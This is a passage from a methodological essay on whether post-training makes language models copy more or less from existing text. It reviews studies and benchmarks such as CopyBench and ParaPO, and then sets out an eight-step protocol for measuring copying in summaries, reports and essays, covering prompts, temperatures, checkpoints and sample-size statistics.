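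Their results for near matches also fit this explanation. Lu and colleagues found that human novels scored 52.2% higher than post-trained models on exact matches, and 102.5% higher when near matches also counted. Combining these averages with the effects of post-training gives a rough estimate for the base models:

- On exact matches, they scored about 94% as high as the human novels.
- With near matches included, they scored only about 54% as high.

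The averages may not cover the same models, so these estimates could be quite inaccurate. But they suggest that much of the base models' apparent originality came from slight variations on existing text. More random sampling would produce this pattern, because an occasional unusual word breaks an exact match but often leaves a near match. Lu and colleagues suggest instead that post-training taught the models a style that people prefer. Both explanations could be partly right.

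Temperature may also help explain why the two studies disagree. If Lu and colleagues used a temperature of 1, a common default, their base models chose words more randomly than Chen and colleagues' base model did at 0.7. Lowering the temperature usually affects a base model more than a post-trained one, so the lower setting could have raised the base model's overlap in Chen and colleagues' study.

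But sampling alone probably can't reverse the result. Tülu 3 overlapped with the Pile half as much as its base model, Llama 3.1. If post-training had only made the base model's most likely words even more likely, the overlap should have stayed the same or risen, so post-training probably also changed which words were most likely.

The effect of tuning on predictability also varies between models. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* found that, on texts from the *New Yorker*, tuning widened the gap between human and model writing for five OLMo models but hardly changed it for Llama 3.1 8B. Tülu 3 starts from the same base model as the Llama model but has different post-training, so the Llama result may not apply to it.

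The only sampling setting Lu and colleagues varied was ChatGPT's top-p, and they again found no significant difference (p = 0.23). If ChatGPT's probabilities were already concentrated on a few words, top-p would have removed little, so the same change could affect a base model more.

Changing the temperature might also have had a larger effect than changing top-p. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that continued documents matched human style very well at temperature 1 but ranked second to last at temperature 0. That study measured style, not copying, but it shows how much temperature can change a model's writing.

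### The corpus

Neither corpus contains all the text the models trained on, so some copied passages could be mistaken for original writing. This problem affects both the base and post-trained versions of a model, but not necessarily equally.

The Pile lacks many of the stock phrases that Tülu 3 could have learned from chatbot-written text in its post-training data. If Tülu 3 used these in place of common web phrases, its overlap with the Pile would fall even if its writing was no more original.

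The results after supervised fine-tuning give some reason to doubt this explanation. Tülu 3 should have learned many of these phrases at that stage, but the overlap for stories and speeches didn't fall until later. The preference data may have introduced other phrases, though, so the published figures don't rule the explanation out.

The two corpora could also differ in which copied passages they contain. If a base model often recites texts that are in the Pile but missing from RedPajama, it will look less original in Chen and colleagues' study. This should be fairly easy to check because both studies searched for exact matches with the same tool, Infini-gram. The researchers could search for each study's existing outputs in the other study's corpus.

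Recording how many documents the matches come from would also help. Lu and colleagues counted how many documents it took to cover half of a text with matches, and found an average of 41.2 for human writing and 13.4 for machine writing. Making the same count for base and post-trained models could help separate recitation, which should draw on a few documents, from the use of common phrases, which should draw on many.

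### Continuing famous books

*COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) avoided one of these problems by giving base and post-trained models the same prompts. Each prompt contained an instruction, mainly to guide the post-trained models, and four examples, mainly to guide the base models. The researchers wrote three versions of each prompt so that the results wouldn't depend on one wording.

In the test of word-for-word copying, models received 200 words from a well-known novel and had to continue the passage. An output counted as copied if its ROUGE-L score against the next 50 words of the book was above 0.8. This version of ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. The test used 758 passages from 16 books, each in three prompt versions, so each model had 2,274 prompts.

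| Base model | Copied by the base model | Copied by post-trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | Instruct: 0.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.4% | Chat: 0.1%; Tülu 2: 1.0%; Tülu 2 with DPO: 0.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0% | Instruct: 0.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.1% | Four versions: 0.0–0.1% |

Post-training greatly reduced copying in the three larger models. Lu and colleagues had also tested Llama 2, Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2 at their largest sizes, so the model family can't by itself explain why they found more overlap after post-training.

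The studies may disagree because they gave models different tasks. Chen, Asai and colleagues gave models a long passage from a famous book, which makes it easy to recite the next lines. Lu and colleagues gave them one sentence from a novel published after RedPajama's cutoff, which most of the models had probably never seen. The test by Lu and colleagues therefore mostly measured how conventional the models' ordinary phrasing was. Post-training could make a model less likely to recite books while making its ordinary phrasing more conventional.

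The other study by Chen and colleagues also found less recitation after post-training. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of book passages, it reproduced much of the continuation in about 16% of cases. The rate fell to 1.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 1.2% after the later stages. For web pages, it fell from 33.4% to 22.1% and then to 19.9%.

Supervised fine-tuning therefore almost eliminated recitation of books but did not reduce the overlap between new stories and existing text. Researchers who measured only one of these would reach different conclusions about supervised fine-tuning depending on which they chose. This doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Tülu 3's new stories also overlapped less with existing text by the end of post-training.

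The low rates in CopyBench may partly come from how it tests models. If a post-trained model refused to continue a copyrighted novel, the refusal would count as no copying. CopyBench also used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty of 1.1. The paper doesn't specify whether the penalty covered the prompt, but if it did, it could have discouraged copying in some models more than others.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also looked for copied plots and characters. They gave models an event from a novel as the beginning of a story, then counted how many other events and characters from the novel appeared in the models' stories. The share of stories with many copied characters fell after post-training in every case, but the share with many copied events sometimes rose. It rose from 1.3% to 2.0% for Mixtral, and from 0.3% to 1.5% for Llama 2 13B with Tülu 2's training and DPO.

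These rates are based on few stories, since 0.3% of the 1,770 prompts per model is about 5 stories and 1.5% is about 27. Two of the three prompt versions also asked for a story distinct from existing copyrighted novels, an instruction that a post-trained model should be better at following. Even so, the results show that a model can repeat fewer sentences from a novel without inventing more of its own plot.

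### The post-training recipe

The difference between the two Tülu 3 checkpoints is the best evidence that the training recipe matters. Both come from the same base model, and the study used the same sampling settings and corpus for both, but the later checkpoint's stories had less than half as much 11-gram overlap as the earlier one's.

Chen and colleagues also tested ParaPO, a form of preference training designed to reduce copying. They found 16,000 passages that a model had largely memorized, had another model paraphrase each one, and used DPO to train the first model to prefer the paraphrase to the original. The table shows the effect on 11-gram overlap in creative writing.

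| Model and extra training | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 17.3% |
| Supervised training on the paraphrases | 17.8% |
| Preference training with random passages | 15.2% |
| Preference training with memorized passages | 12.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B, no extra training | 8.7% |
| Preference training with memorized passages | 5.5% |

Supervised training on paraphrases did not reduce the base model's copying, but using DPO to train it to prefer the paraphrases over the originals did. This may be because supervised training only makes the paraphrase more likely, while DPO can also make the memorized original less likely. However, the supervised version used LoRA and a different learning rate, so the type of training may not account for the whole difference.

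The method's drawback was that the base model's success at reproducing famous books and poems on request fell from 26.5% to 1.5%. Ordinary post-training did not cause this drop. Tülu 3 scored 28.0%, so it could still recite famous texts when asked, even though it copied less in its own stories.

These results show that preference training can reduce copying if the rejected answers contain more copied text than the preferred ones. Ordinary preference data doesn't pair memorized passages with paraphrases, though, so the results don't explain why Tülu 3's overlap fell. Preference training could also increase copying if the preferred answers contain more familiar wording, much as labelers' preferences led Ziegler and colleagues' models to copy whole sentences.

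The two studies could therefore disagree because their models were post-trained with different recipes. In CopyBench, the same base model, Llama 2 70B, copied from books in 0.1% of cases after Meta's post-training and in 1.0% after Tülu 2's supervised training. But Lu and colleagues didn't test intermediate checkpoints, so it is unclear which stage increased the overlap in their models. Their prompts and sampling settings could also have caused part of the increase.

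To find out, researchers could test the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 pairs with the crossed design described earlier, at temperatures of 0.7 and 1, and check every output against both corpora. If the Llama 2 pair still showed more overlap after post-training and the Llama 3.1 pair still showed less, the cause would have to be the models or their training. If post-training increased overlap in both pairs at some temperatures or with some prompts and reduced it with others, the original disagreement would mostly come from how the original researchers ran their tests.

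## Telling a limit of the model from a habit learned in post-training

A post-trained model that copies heavily from the articles it summarizes may be unable to rephrase them accurately, or it may have learned in post-training not to rephrase. A researcher can't tell which from the copy rates of the base and post-trained models alone, even if the base model was measured with a good prompt, matched settings and few failed outputs.

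| Base model, compared with the post-trained one | Explanations still open | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Copies as much | Neither version can rephrase accurately, or the base model learned to copy from its pretraining data or the prompt | Draw many samples from both |
| Copies less, equally accurate | Post-training taught the habit, or more random sampling broke up the base model's copied passages | Compare probabilities on the same text, then test the checkpoints |
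| Copies less, less accurate | Rephrasing costs accuracy, or the base model is worse for another reason, such as a poor prompt | Look for base summaries that are both accurate and uncopied |
| Copies more | Post-training taught rephrasing, or the prompt led the base model to reprint the article | Try other prompts, then test the checkpoints |

The second row is the best evidence of a habit, but it is easy to confuse with the third. Ziegler and colleagues' base model belongs in the third, because copying went with accuracy in their study. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) found a similar trade-off in answers with citations. From the most extractive answers to the most abstractive, perceived usefulness more than tripled, but citation coverage, which measures how well the cited sources supported the text, fell by over half. People also took three times as long to check cited sentences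 in the abstractive answers as in answers built from quotations. Hurried raters may therefore miss errors in a base model's paraphrases and wrongly place it in the second row instead of the third.

The post-trained model needs testing too, and the simplest way is to ask it for a summary in its own words. If the summary is accurate and uncopied, the model can rephrase, and its usual copying is a habit. If the summary garbles the facts, the copying is more likely to come from a limit of the model. The result can differ within one article, because a model may be able to reword a sentence about attendance but not a legal definition.

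### Comparing probabilities on the same text

A researcher can avoid much of the trouble with prompts by not asking the base model to write anything. Both models get the same article and the same partial summary, and the researcher looks up the probability each assigns to two fixed continuations, one copied from the article and one a faithful paraphrase. For a model M, a source s and a partial answer a:

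D(M) = log P_M(copied words | s, a) − log P_M(paraphrase | s, a)

shift = D(post-trained) − D(base)

The log probability of a continuation is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. A positive shift means post-training raised the odds of the copied words relative to the paraphrase.

Suppose the article contains "Repairing the roof would cost $2.1 million", and the partial summary is "The council will close the Hallam Road pool in March." The paraphrase is "Roof repairs would need $2.1 million". These log probabilities are invented:

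| | Copied words | Paraphrase | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −6.0 | −9.0 | 3.0 |
| Post-trained model | −3.0 | −10.0 | 7.0 |

The shift is 4.0, so post-training multiplied the odds of copying by e⁴, or about 55. The two continuations should be about the same length in tokens, because longer continuations usually get lower probabilities.

The base model also gives the copied words a higher probability than the paraphrase here, but that is weak evidence of how often it would copy. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) points out that different wordings of one idea, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for the same probability. The copied sentence has only one wording, while the paraphrase shares probability with many others that are just as good. Writing several paraphrases and adding up their probabilities reduces this bias.

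Post-training can also produce a shift just by sharpening the probabilities, as a lower temperature does, because sharpening widens whatever preference the base model already had. Comparing only the first word where the two continuations differ can distinguish this from a change in preference. Suppose the base model gives "Repairing" a probability of 0.30 and "Roof" 0.45, so the log of their ratio is −0.41. After post-training the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.20, and the log ratio is +1.25. Sharpening alone would have made −0.41 more negative, so post-training must have changed which word the model prefers.

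Competing wordings can't explain the result either. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that these wordings can't change a model's preferred answer if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two choices. Here the post-trained model gives all other words a total probability of 0.10, and the gap is 0.50.

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2022) reports a related test of 23 models, which compared the scores each model gave to a faithful and an unfaithful summary of the same article. The base model BLOOM scored the faithful summary higher 72.4% of the time when other models had written the unfaithful one. This fell to 9.6% when the unfaithful summary consisted of sentences copied from the article, which can mislead out of context.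 A model can therefore have a strong preference for copied text before any post-training.

The size of that preference is less certain, partly because different wordings of the same summary compete for probability. Tam and colleagues also scored each summary by how much the article raised its log probability, but they suspect that this score favors copied text. Plain log probabilities are therefore safer for studying copying.

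The partial summary can bias the comparison too. A prefix written by one model favors that model, because it leads into text to which the model assigns high probability. Tam and colleagues saw a similar effect when summarization models scored one another's unfaithful summaries, and each model was worst at rejecting its own. A prefix that already contains copied text also makes both models likely to continue copying. The researcher can repeat the test with a human-written prefix and one from each model, and trust the shift only if it has the same sign with all three.

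### How often the two models choose the same word

In the best-known comparison of this kind, Lin and colleagues checked how a base model ranked every token of a chat model's answers. The chat model always output its most likely token, so the test measures how often the two models' top choices agree. They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked the token first, and shifted if it ranked the token below third.

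In the Llama 2 pair, the two models' top choices agreed at more than three-quarters of positions. The paper also tested two pairs made by supervised fine-tuning of Llama 2 and Mistral, and found that 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted in each of the three pairs. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "Remember". In an answer about a dog breed, the breed's name, weight and length were mostly at unshifted positions.

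Two models can show high agreement and still differ in how much they copy, because a copied sentence is easy to predict once it has begun. Suppose a post-trained model's summary consists of ten copied sentences of 20 tokens each, and the base model disagrees only with the first token of each. The models agree at 95% of positions, yet the base model might have copied none of those sentences if it had been writing the summary. Agreement at the start of copied passages is therefore far more informative about copying than average agreement.

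Later studies of long mathematical answers confirm that the models agree at most positions, but they do not confirm that the differences are mainly stylistic. *Sparse but Critical* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using text those versions had written. The original and trained models gave nearly identical probabilities at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with another. As in the older study, the differences were largest near the start. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions, throughout the answer. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which reused Lin and colleagues' method, also found that reinforcement learning shifted far fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning.

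Agreement also falls a little on harder problems. In *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (2026), a base model and a reference model shared their top choice at 93.11% of positions on the easiest problems and 90.79% on the hardest. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) groups positions by how far through the answer they come, because the 500th token may be near the end of one answer and in the middle of a longer one.

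Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, show how much a few token choices can matter. They had Qwen3-4B-Base attempt 120 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Wherever its top choice of token differed from that of its reinforcement-trained version, at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's choice. The score rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%, and the answers became nearly twice as long. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, produced about a third of the gain.

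They also examined 9,099 of these replacements in successful answers to problems the base model had never solved. About 75% changed ordinary content words or phrasing, and less than 3% were openings or pauses such as "Wait". The stylistic pattern in the 2023 study may therefore be specific to short chat answers, or to the kind of post-training its models had.

The same method could test copying in summaries, although no study seems to have tried it. The post-trained model would write the summary, but software would substitute the base model's preferred word wherever the two models disagreed. If copying fell sharply and accuracy held, a few learned choices about how to begin a sentence would explain most of the copying. If accuracy fell too, copying may have helped keep the summaries accurate, or mixing the two models' words may have disrupted the text. The Qwen Pilot Team found that inserting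 about 29 of the base model's tokens into each answer was enough to cut one trained model's AIME score from 25.5% to about 8%, the base model's level, although most of the inserted tokens looked reasonable.

### Drawing many samples

A base model that usually copies or makes mistakes may still write an accurate summary in its own words now and then. Drawing many samples for each article can show this. A sample succeeds if it covers a fixed list of the article's main facts, contains no errors and stays below a set density. From n samples with c successes, the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds is:

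success@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 64 samples, success@16 is 44%. Researchers who test models on mathematics and code call the same quantity pass@k.

In mathematics, a base model often looks much more capable when it gets many attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.3% of the AIME problems with one attempt, while a trained version solved 19.8%. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained version 61.4%. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's one-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered its 64-attempt score from 66.7% to 63.3%. These results suggest that training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Similarly, a post-trained model's copying could hide an ability to paraphrase.

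Reinforcement learning sometimes improves a model beyond what its starting version achieves with many more attempts. In *KARL* (2026), a search agent trained this way did better with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen. A model in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) solved none of a set of puzzles in 128 attempts each, then solved all of them after further reinforcement learning in stages. That model was instruction-trained rather than a base model, but the result shows that repeated failure doesn't prove a permanent limit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the current view as a compromise, in which training mainly sharpens what a model can already do but may add new behavior near the edge of its ability.

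A base model may also be able to do a task but succeed too rarely for the samples to show it. Even if all 128 samples for an article fail, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence). *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore treats many-sample scores as only one measure of what a base model can do.

An apparent success can also mislead. If an automatic check wrongly passes 1% of bad summaries, it has a 92% chance of passing at least one of 256 independent bad summaries. People therefore need to read the samples that pass and check them against the training data, in case the model has recited somebody else's summary of the same event.

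A confirmed success shows that the base model can do the task, but post-training may have weakened the ability. Drawing the same number of samples from the post-trained model tests this. If a few of those summaries are also accurate and uncopied, the post-trained model still has the ability, and its usual copying looks more like a habit.

### Testing every checkpoint

When a developer publishes the checkpoints between the base and final models, a researcher can give each one the same articles and prompts. In this invented series, density measures copying, and the last column gives the share of accurate summaries:

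| Checkpoint | Density | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.0 | 60% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.2 | 85% |
| After preference training | 7.5 | 86% |
| Final model | 7.6 | 86% |

The first and last rows alone fit both explanations, because copying and accuracy rose together. The second row makes a habit much more likely. After supervised fine-tuning, the model could already write accurate summaries with little copying, and preference training then more than doubled the density with almost no gain in accuracy.

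The data from the stage where copying rises can help confirm the cause. If that stage is supervised fine-tuning, the researcher can measure the density of the example summaries. If preference training caused the rise, the preferred answers should copy more than the rejected ones. If reinforcement learning caused it, summaries that copy more should earn higher rewards than other summaries of the same article.

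Stages of post-training can have opposite effects. In Chen and colleagues' study, overlap in stories fell only after supervised fine-tuning. Stages also change how random a model's choices are. In one series of checkpoints that Yang and colleagues tested on story writing, supervised fine-tuning cut the average number of plausible next tokens from 4.05 to 2.35, and two kinds of preference training each lowered it to 2.17. Each intermediate checkpoint therefore needs the same sweep of temperatures as the base and final models.

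The effect of a training stage can also depend on the stages before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to the same pretraining checkpoint with and without supervised fine-tuning first. Reinforcement learning alone improved results on school mathematics whether the model had 1 attempt at each problem or 32. When fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. A series of checkpoints therefore shows what each stage did in that order, and the same stage might affect copying differently in another recipe.

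### When a base model is bad at copying

A low copy rate can also come from a limited ability to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) tested small base models on a random sequence of tokens repeated once, so that a model could predict the second half perfectly by copying the first. When the whole input was 2,048 tokens long, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters predicted the second half worse than a uniform guess would. A model this poor at exact repetition might copy little from a long article even if it had no tendency to rephrase.

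Godey and Artzi added a component that points to an earlier position in the text and proposes the token found there. The model combines this with its ordinary prediction:

p(v) = (1 − λ) p_ordinary(v) + λ p_copy(v)

Here v is a possible next token, and λ is the weight on copying, which the model sets at each step. The researchers trained models with and without the component from scratch, at sizes from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Those with it learned faster, reaching the ordinary models' final loss with as little as half the training. They also copied random sequences better and did better on most benchmarks. They predicted words more accurately even where λ was close to zero, so the benefit went beyond copying.

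The table shows the 1.7-billion-parameter models' average scores on LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs. Fine-tuning used Tülu 3's supervised data. Each layer of the sliding-window model can attend to only the last 256 tokens, and the hybrid mixes such layers with ones that can attend to all earlier tokens.

| Attention | Base: ordinary / copying | Gain | Fine-tuned: ordinary / copying | Gain |
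|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10.4 / 12.2 | 1.7 | 20.7 / 21.4 | 0.6 |
| Sliding window | 7.4 / 13.4 | 5.9 | 15.4 / 18.1 | 2.7 |
| Hybrid | 9.5 / 14.3 | 4.7 | 19.3 / 21.1 | 1.9 |

Fine-tuning removed more than half of the gain in every case, probably in part because it taught the ordinary models to do tasks that the copying component had made easier for the base models. The largest gains before fine-tuning were 16 to 29 points, on a classification task where the model could copy the label from examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning, the full-attention model with the component did worse on that task than the ordinary one. A gap between base models therefore may not be a fixed difference in ability, since some of it may disappear once both models can do the task.

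Before fine-tuning, the component improved the sliding-window and hybrid models' scores on all three summarization tasks but lowered the full-attention model's average from 11.8 to 10.2. These scores don't measure how much the summaries copied. Godey and Artzi have released their checkpoints, so a researcher could measure that, and could also record λ before and after fine-tuning to see whether the models come to rely more on copying. For other small base models, a quick way to check whether a low copy rate reflects rephrasing or an inability to copy is to ask them to repeat a passage exactly.

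## A protocol for summaries, reports and essays

A small team can measure how post-training affects copying by using one open-weight model family, as long as the developer has published the base model, the final model and the checkpoints between them. The work has eight steps: fixing the question and the measure, choosing the sources, writing the prompts, running a pilot, freezing the filters, generating the texts, scoring them and analyzing the scores.

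No published standard seems to cover all of this, but some cover parts of it. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) fixes the prompts, examples and scoring rules for testing base models on ten multiple-choice tests. Without such rules, scores from different papers can't be compared. On one of the tests, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B were less than a point apart on a public leaderboard but 11 points apart in Meta's figures. Developers still use the standard. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports running a fixed version of the OLMES code on a public OLMo 2 checkpoint and reproducing the published score exactly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

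Multiple-choice tests involve no long-form writing, though. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a broader guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators. It mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A copy rate measures that likelihood, but much of the guide's advice still applies.

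### Step 1: fix the question and the measure

The main question should name the models, task, prompt, temperature and measure. For example, the team could ask whether more of the final model's summaries than the base model's contain at least 20 consecutive words from the article, when both models are given the same articles and continuation prompt at a temperature of 0.7. The team also decides how large a difference would matter, such as 5 percentage points.

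Every other comparison is secondary. The full grid described below allows 36 comparisons between the base and final models. Testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about two false positives even if the models copied equally.

The table gives a starting point for each task. It lists the failures that seem most likely given how base models work, and the pilot will show how common they are.

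| Task | Preferred prompt | Main copy measure | Likely commonest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, about 100 words | The article without its headline, then a cue such as "TL;DR:" | Share of summaries with a run of 20 or more words from the article | Comments or a new article follow the summary |
| Report, about 800 words | Two human-written reports with their source notes, then the new notes | Density against the notes, in 200-word windows | The model restates the notes one after another |
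| Essay, about 800 words | A title, an invented byline and the first words of a human-written essay | Share of words in runs of eight or more that occur in the training data | The essay turns into reader comments or an author biography |

Restated notes are hard to classify because they count as both failed reports and copying. A filter should reject them only if they lack something a report needs, such as a conclusion, and never for their wording.

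The team should publish this plan before generating the main data. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes a six-phase procedure for AI evaluations in which evaluators submit their plan to a time-stamped repository and later explain any departures from it. In that procedure, pilots come after registration. In a study of copying, the team uses the pilot to choose prompts, so registering twice works better. The first registration contains the question, the measure and the rule for choosing prompts. The second, made just before the main run, adds the chosen prompts and filters.

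### Step 2: choose the sources

The articles, notes and essay openings should date from after the final model's training cutoff, counting its post-training data. Otherwise a model could repeat the article, or someone else's summary of it, from memory. If the developer doesn't state a cutoff, the release date is a safe substitute. For Olmo 3, which came out in late 2025, articles from the second half of 2026 qualify.

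Recent text is a better choice than older text for a study of copying, even though some of it comes from chatbots, because recitation is the bigger danger. Peeperkorn and colleagues used older stories to avoid chatbot text. Taking recent text from publications with named writers and a stated policy against generated text reduces that risk.

The team needs separate sources for the pilot and the main run. The International Network recommends using two to five items for first experiments, then 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning the prompts and 20% to 30% for the final test. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of items matters more. News articles are easy to find, so the team can use 5 for first experiments, 20 for the pilot and 200 for the main run.

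The 200 articles should cover 200 different events. Ten articles about the same council vote may share quotations and wording from one press release, so they provide much less information than ten unrelated articles.

### Step 3: write the prompts

Each task needs four forms of prompt: continuation, few-shot, transcript and chat template. The source, the requested length and any opening words stay the same in all four. Peeperkorn and colleagues cut their 20-token openings with one tokenizer for every model, so that each model got the same words.

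Each form also needs about three wordings, to show how much the result depends on small changes to the prompt. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, used up to ten versions of each question, nearly all written by a language model. Rewording an instruction is less useful with a base model, because every version is still an instruction. The continuation prompts should differ in their cue or layout instead.

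Testing software can change more of the prompt than the user intended. lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, part of the manual for a widely used testing program, describes an option called `--apply_chat_template`. Turning it on has three effects:

- It wraps the prompt in the model's chat template.
- It splits few-shot examples into separate user and assistant turns, unless the user also sets `--fewshot_as_multiturn false`.
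- It removes the space that normally separates the prompt from the answer.

A team that compares runs with and without this option is therefore also comparing two layouts of the examples.

The same program has a setting, `gen_prefix`, for supplying a response's opening words. It puts them after the marker that begins the assistant's turn if there is a chat template, and at the end of the prompt otherwise. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a similar option, `continue_final_message`, which removes the marker that would end the turn so that the model continues from the opening words.

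lm-evaluation-harness' *Common Pitfalls* recommends `--write_out`, which displays the exact text that reaches the model. The page also warns that asking for zero examples may differ from leaving the number unset, because some tasks have their own default.

### The grid

The full grid has 144 cells, from three tasks, four checkpoints (base, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and final), four forms of prompt and three temperatures. With 200 sources and five samples per source, each cell contains 1,000 texts.

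Few teams will need all of it. The numbers in this table show which combinations to run first:

| Checkpoint | Continuation | Few-shot | Transcript | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After preference training | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Final | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For reports, the continuation and few-shot columns are swapped. The five combinations marked 1 are enough for a small study of one task, with 5,000 texts at one temperature or 10,000 at two.

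The next table shows what each cut to the full grid saves and costs. The savings overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Cut | Cells saved | What the study can no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template on the base model | 9 | How the real template affects the base model |
| Few-shot prompts | 36 | Whether examples change the copy rate, and often the base model's best reports |
| One of the three temperatures | 48 | Part of the curve for comparing the models at equal quality |
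| Essays | 48 | Training-data copying when the prompt contains no source |
| Both intermediate checkpoints | 72 | Which training stage changed the copy rate |

If the base model never trained on the chat template's markers, running it with the template is the first condition to drop. The comparison of the base and final models under the same prompt is the last to drop.

A team can also compare the base and final models first, and run the intermediate checkpoints only if those two differ. It would then miss the effects of two stages if they cancelled each other out.

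If there is money to spare, an earlier base checkpoint is a good addition. Olmo 3's midtraining included instruction data, so the checkpoint saved before midtraining is a cleaner starting point. Ettinger and colleagues report that midtraining raised the 7B model's average score from 23.5 to 59.8 on mathematics, but only from 68.5 to 71.3 on written answers to questions. The earlier checkpoint may therefore be good enough for writing tasks, though it needs short prompts because it hasn't had the long-document stage.

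*How2Everything* (2026) scored models on writing how-to instructions. OLMo 2 1B scored 1.59 after pretraining, 6.39 after midtraining and 5.96 after post-training. Comparing only the midtrained and post-trained checkpoints would show little change and miss the fourfold increase during midtraining.

Temperatures of 0.4, 0.7 and 1 would suit most models, with top-p, top-k and all repetition penalties off. Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce random error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 makes the model give the same answer to a question every time, but it triples the variance between questions, which extra samples per question can't reduce.

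### Steps 4 and 5: run the pilot and freeze the filters

The pilot tests whether each prompt produces the right kind of text. For summaries, it uses 20 articles, four forms of prompt, three wordings of each form and two models. One sample per combination gives 480 texts. Two people read the texts without knowing which model or prompt produced them, and record whether each one is a summary and whether it contains an error.

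Broader judgments of quality are less reliable. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with their paid labelers 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The team then uses the base model's success rate to choose a wording for each form of prompt, without looking at copy rates. A reasonable rule is to accept a prompt if at least 80% of the base model's texts are real summaries. If no prompt passes, the team can try a few-shot prompt or a larger model before starting the main run.

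Both models should get the same wording in the main comparison. The OLMES rules allow more freedom, because evaluators test each model in two question formats and keep the higher score. The International Network also lets prompts differ when the goal is to measure each model's best performance, but it treats identical scoring as essential. A team could also compare the models' best performance by giving each one the prompt that produced its most accurate summaries, and report those results separately.

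The pilot is also the time to test the equipment:

- Run a public benchmark on each checkpoint and compare the scores with the developer's. The International Network warns that a wrong chat template or heavy compression of the weights can change a model's behavior without an obvious sign.
- Generate two sets of texts from the same model and compare their copy rates. The difference should be close to zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test.
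- Paste a 20-word run from the article into a tenth of the texts and check that the scoring program finds every one.

After the pilot, the team writes down its filters, stops changing them and commits to reporting copy rates both before and after filtering.

### Steps 6 and 7: generate and score the texts

The main run uses the same number of samples per source for every cell. The team saves every prompt, every output, the reason each output ended, and the versions of the model and software. The team needs these records even with a fixed seed or a temperature of 0. The International Network notes that outputs can vary even at temperature 0, for example with how a server groups requests.

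The same code then computes the copy measures for every cell. It removes opening words the researcher supplied, compares the text with its source and any examples, and searches the training data last.

The team also needs accuracy scores, but people can't read all the texts. A language model can grade them if its grades match human ones on a sample, but the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones. Grading the same texts with two models and two sets of instructions would show how large this added error is.

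### Step 8: analyze the scores

Suppose each model writes five summaries of each of 200 articles. Summaries of the same article tend to copy to a similar degree, so these 1,000 are worth fewer than 1,000 independent ones. The within-source correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results for one article are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different articles) to 1 (always the same). With n sources and K samples each:

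effective samples = nK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With an invented correlation of 0.3, this gives 1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 455. Other designs give these numbers:

| Sources | Samples per source | Texts | Effective samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 541 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 909 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Once a team has five samples per source article, adding new articles is a much better use of computing time than drawing more samples. A set of 200 articles can yield at most 667 effective samples, however many the team draws.

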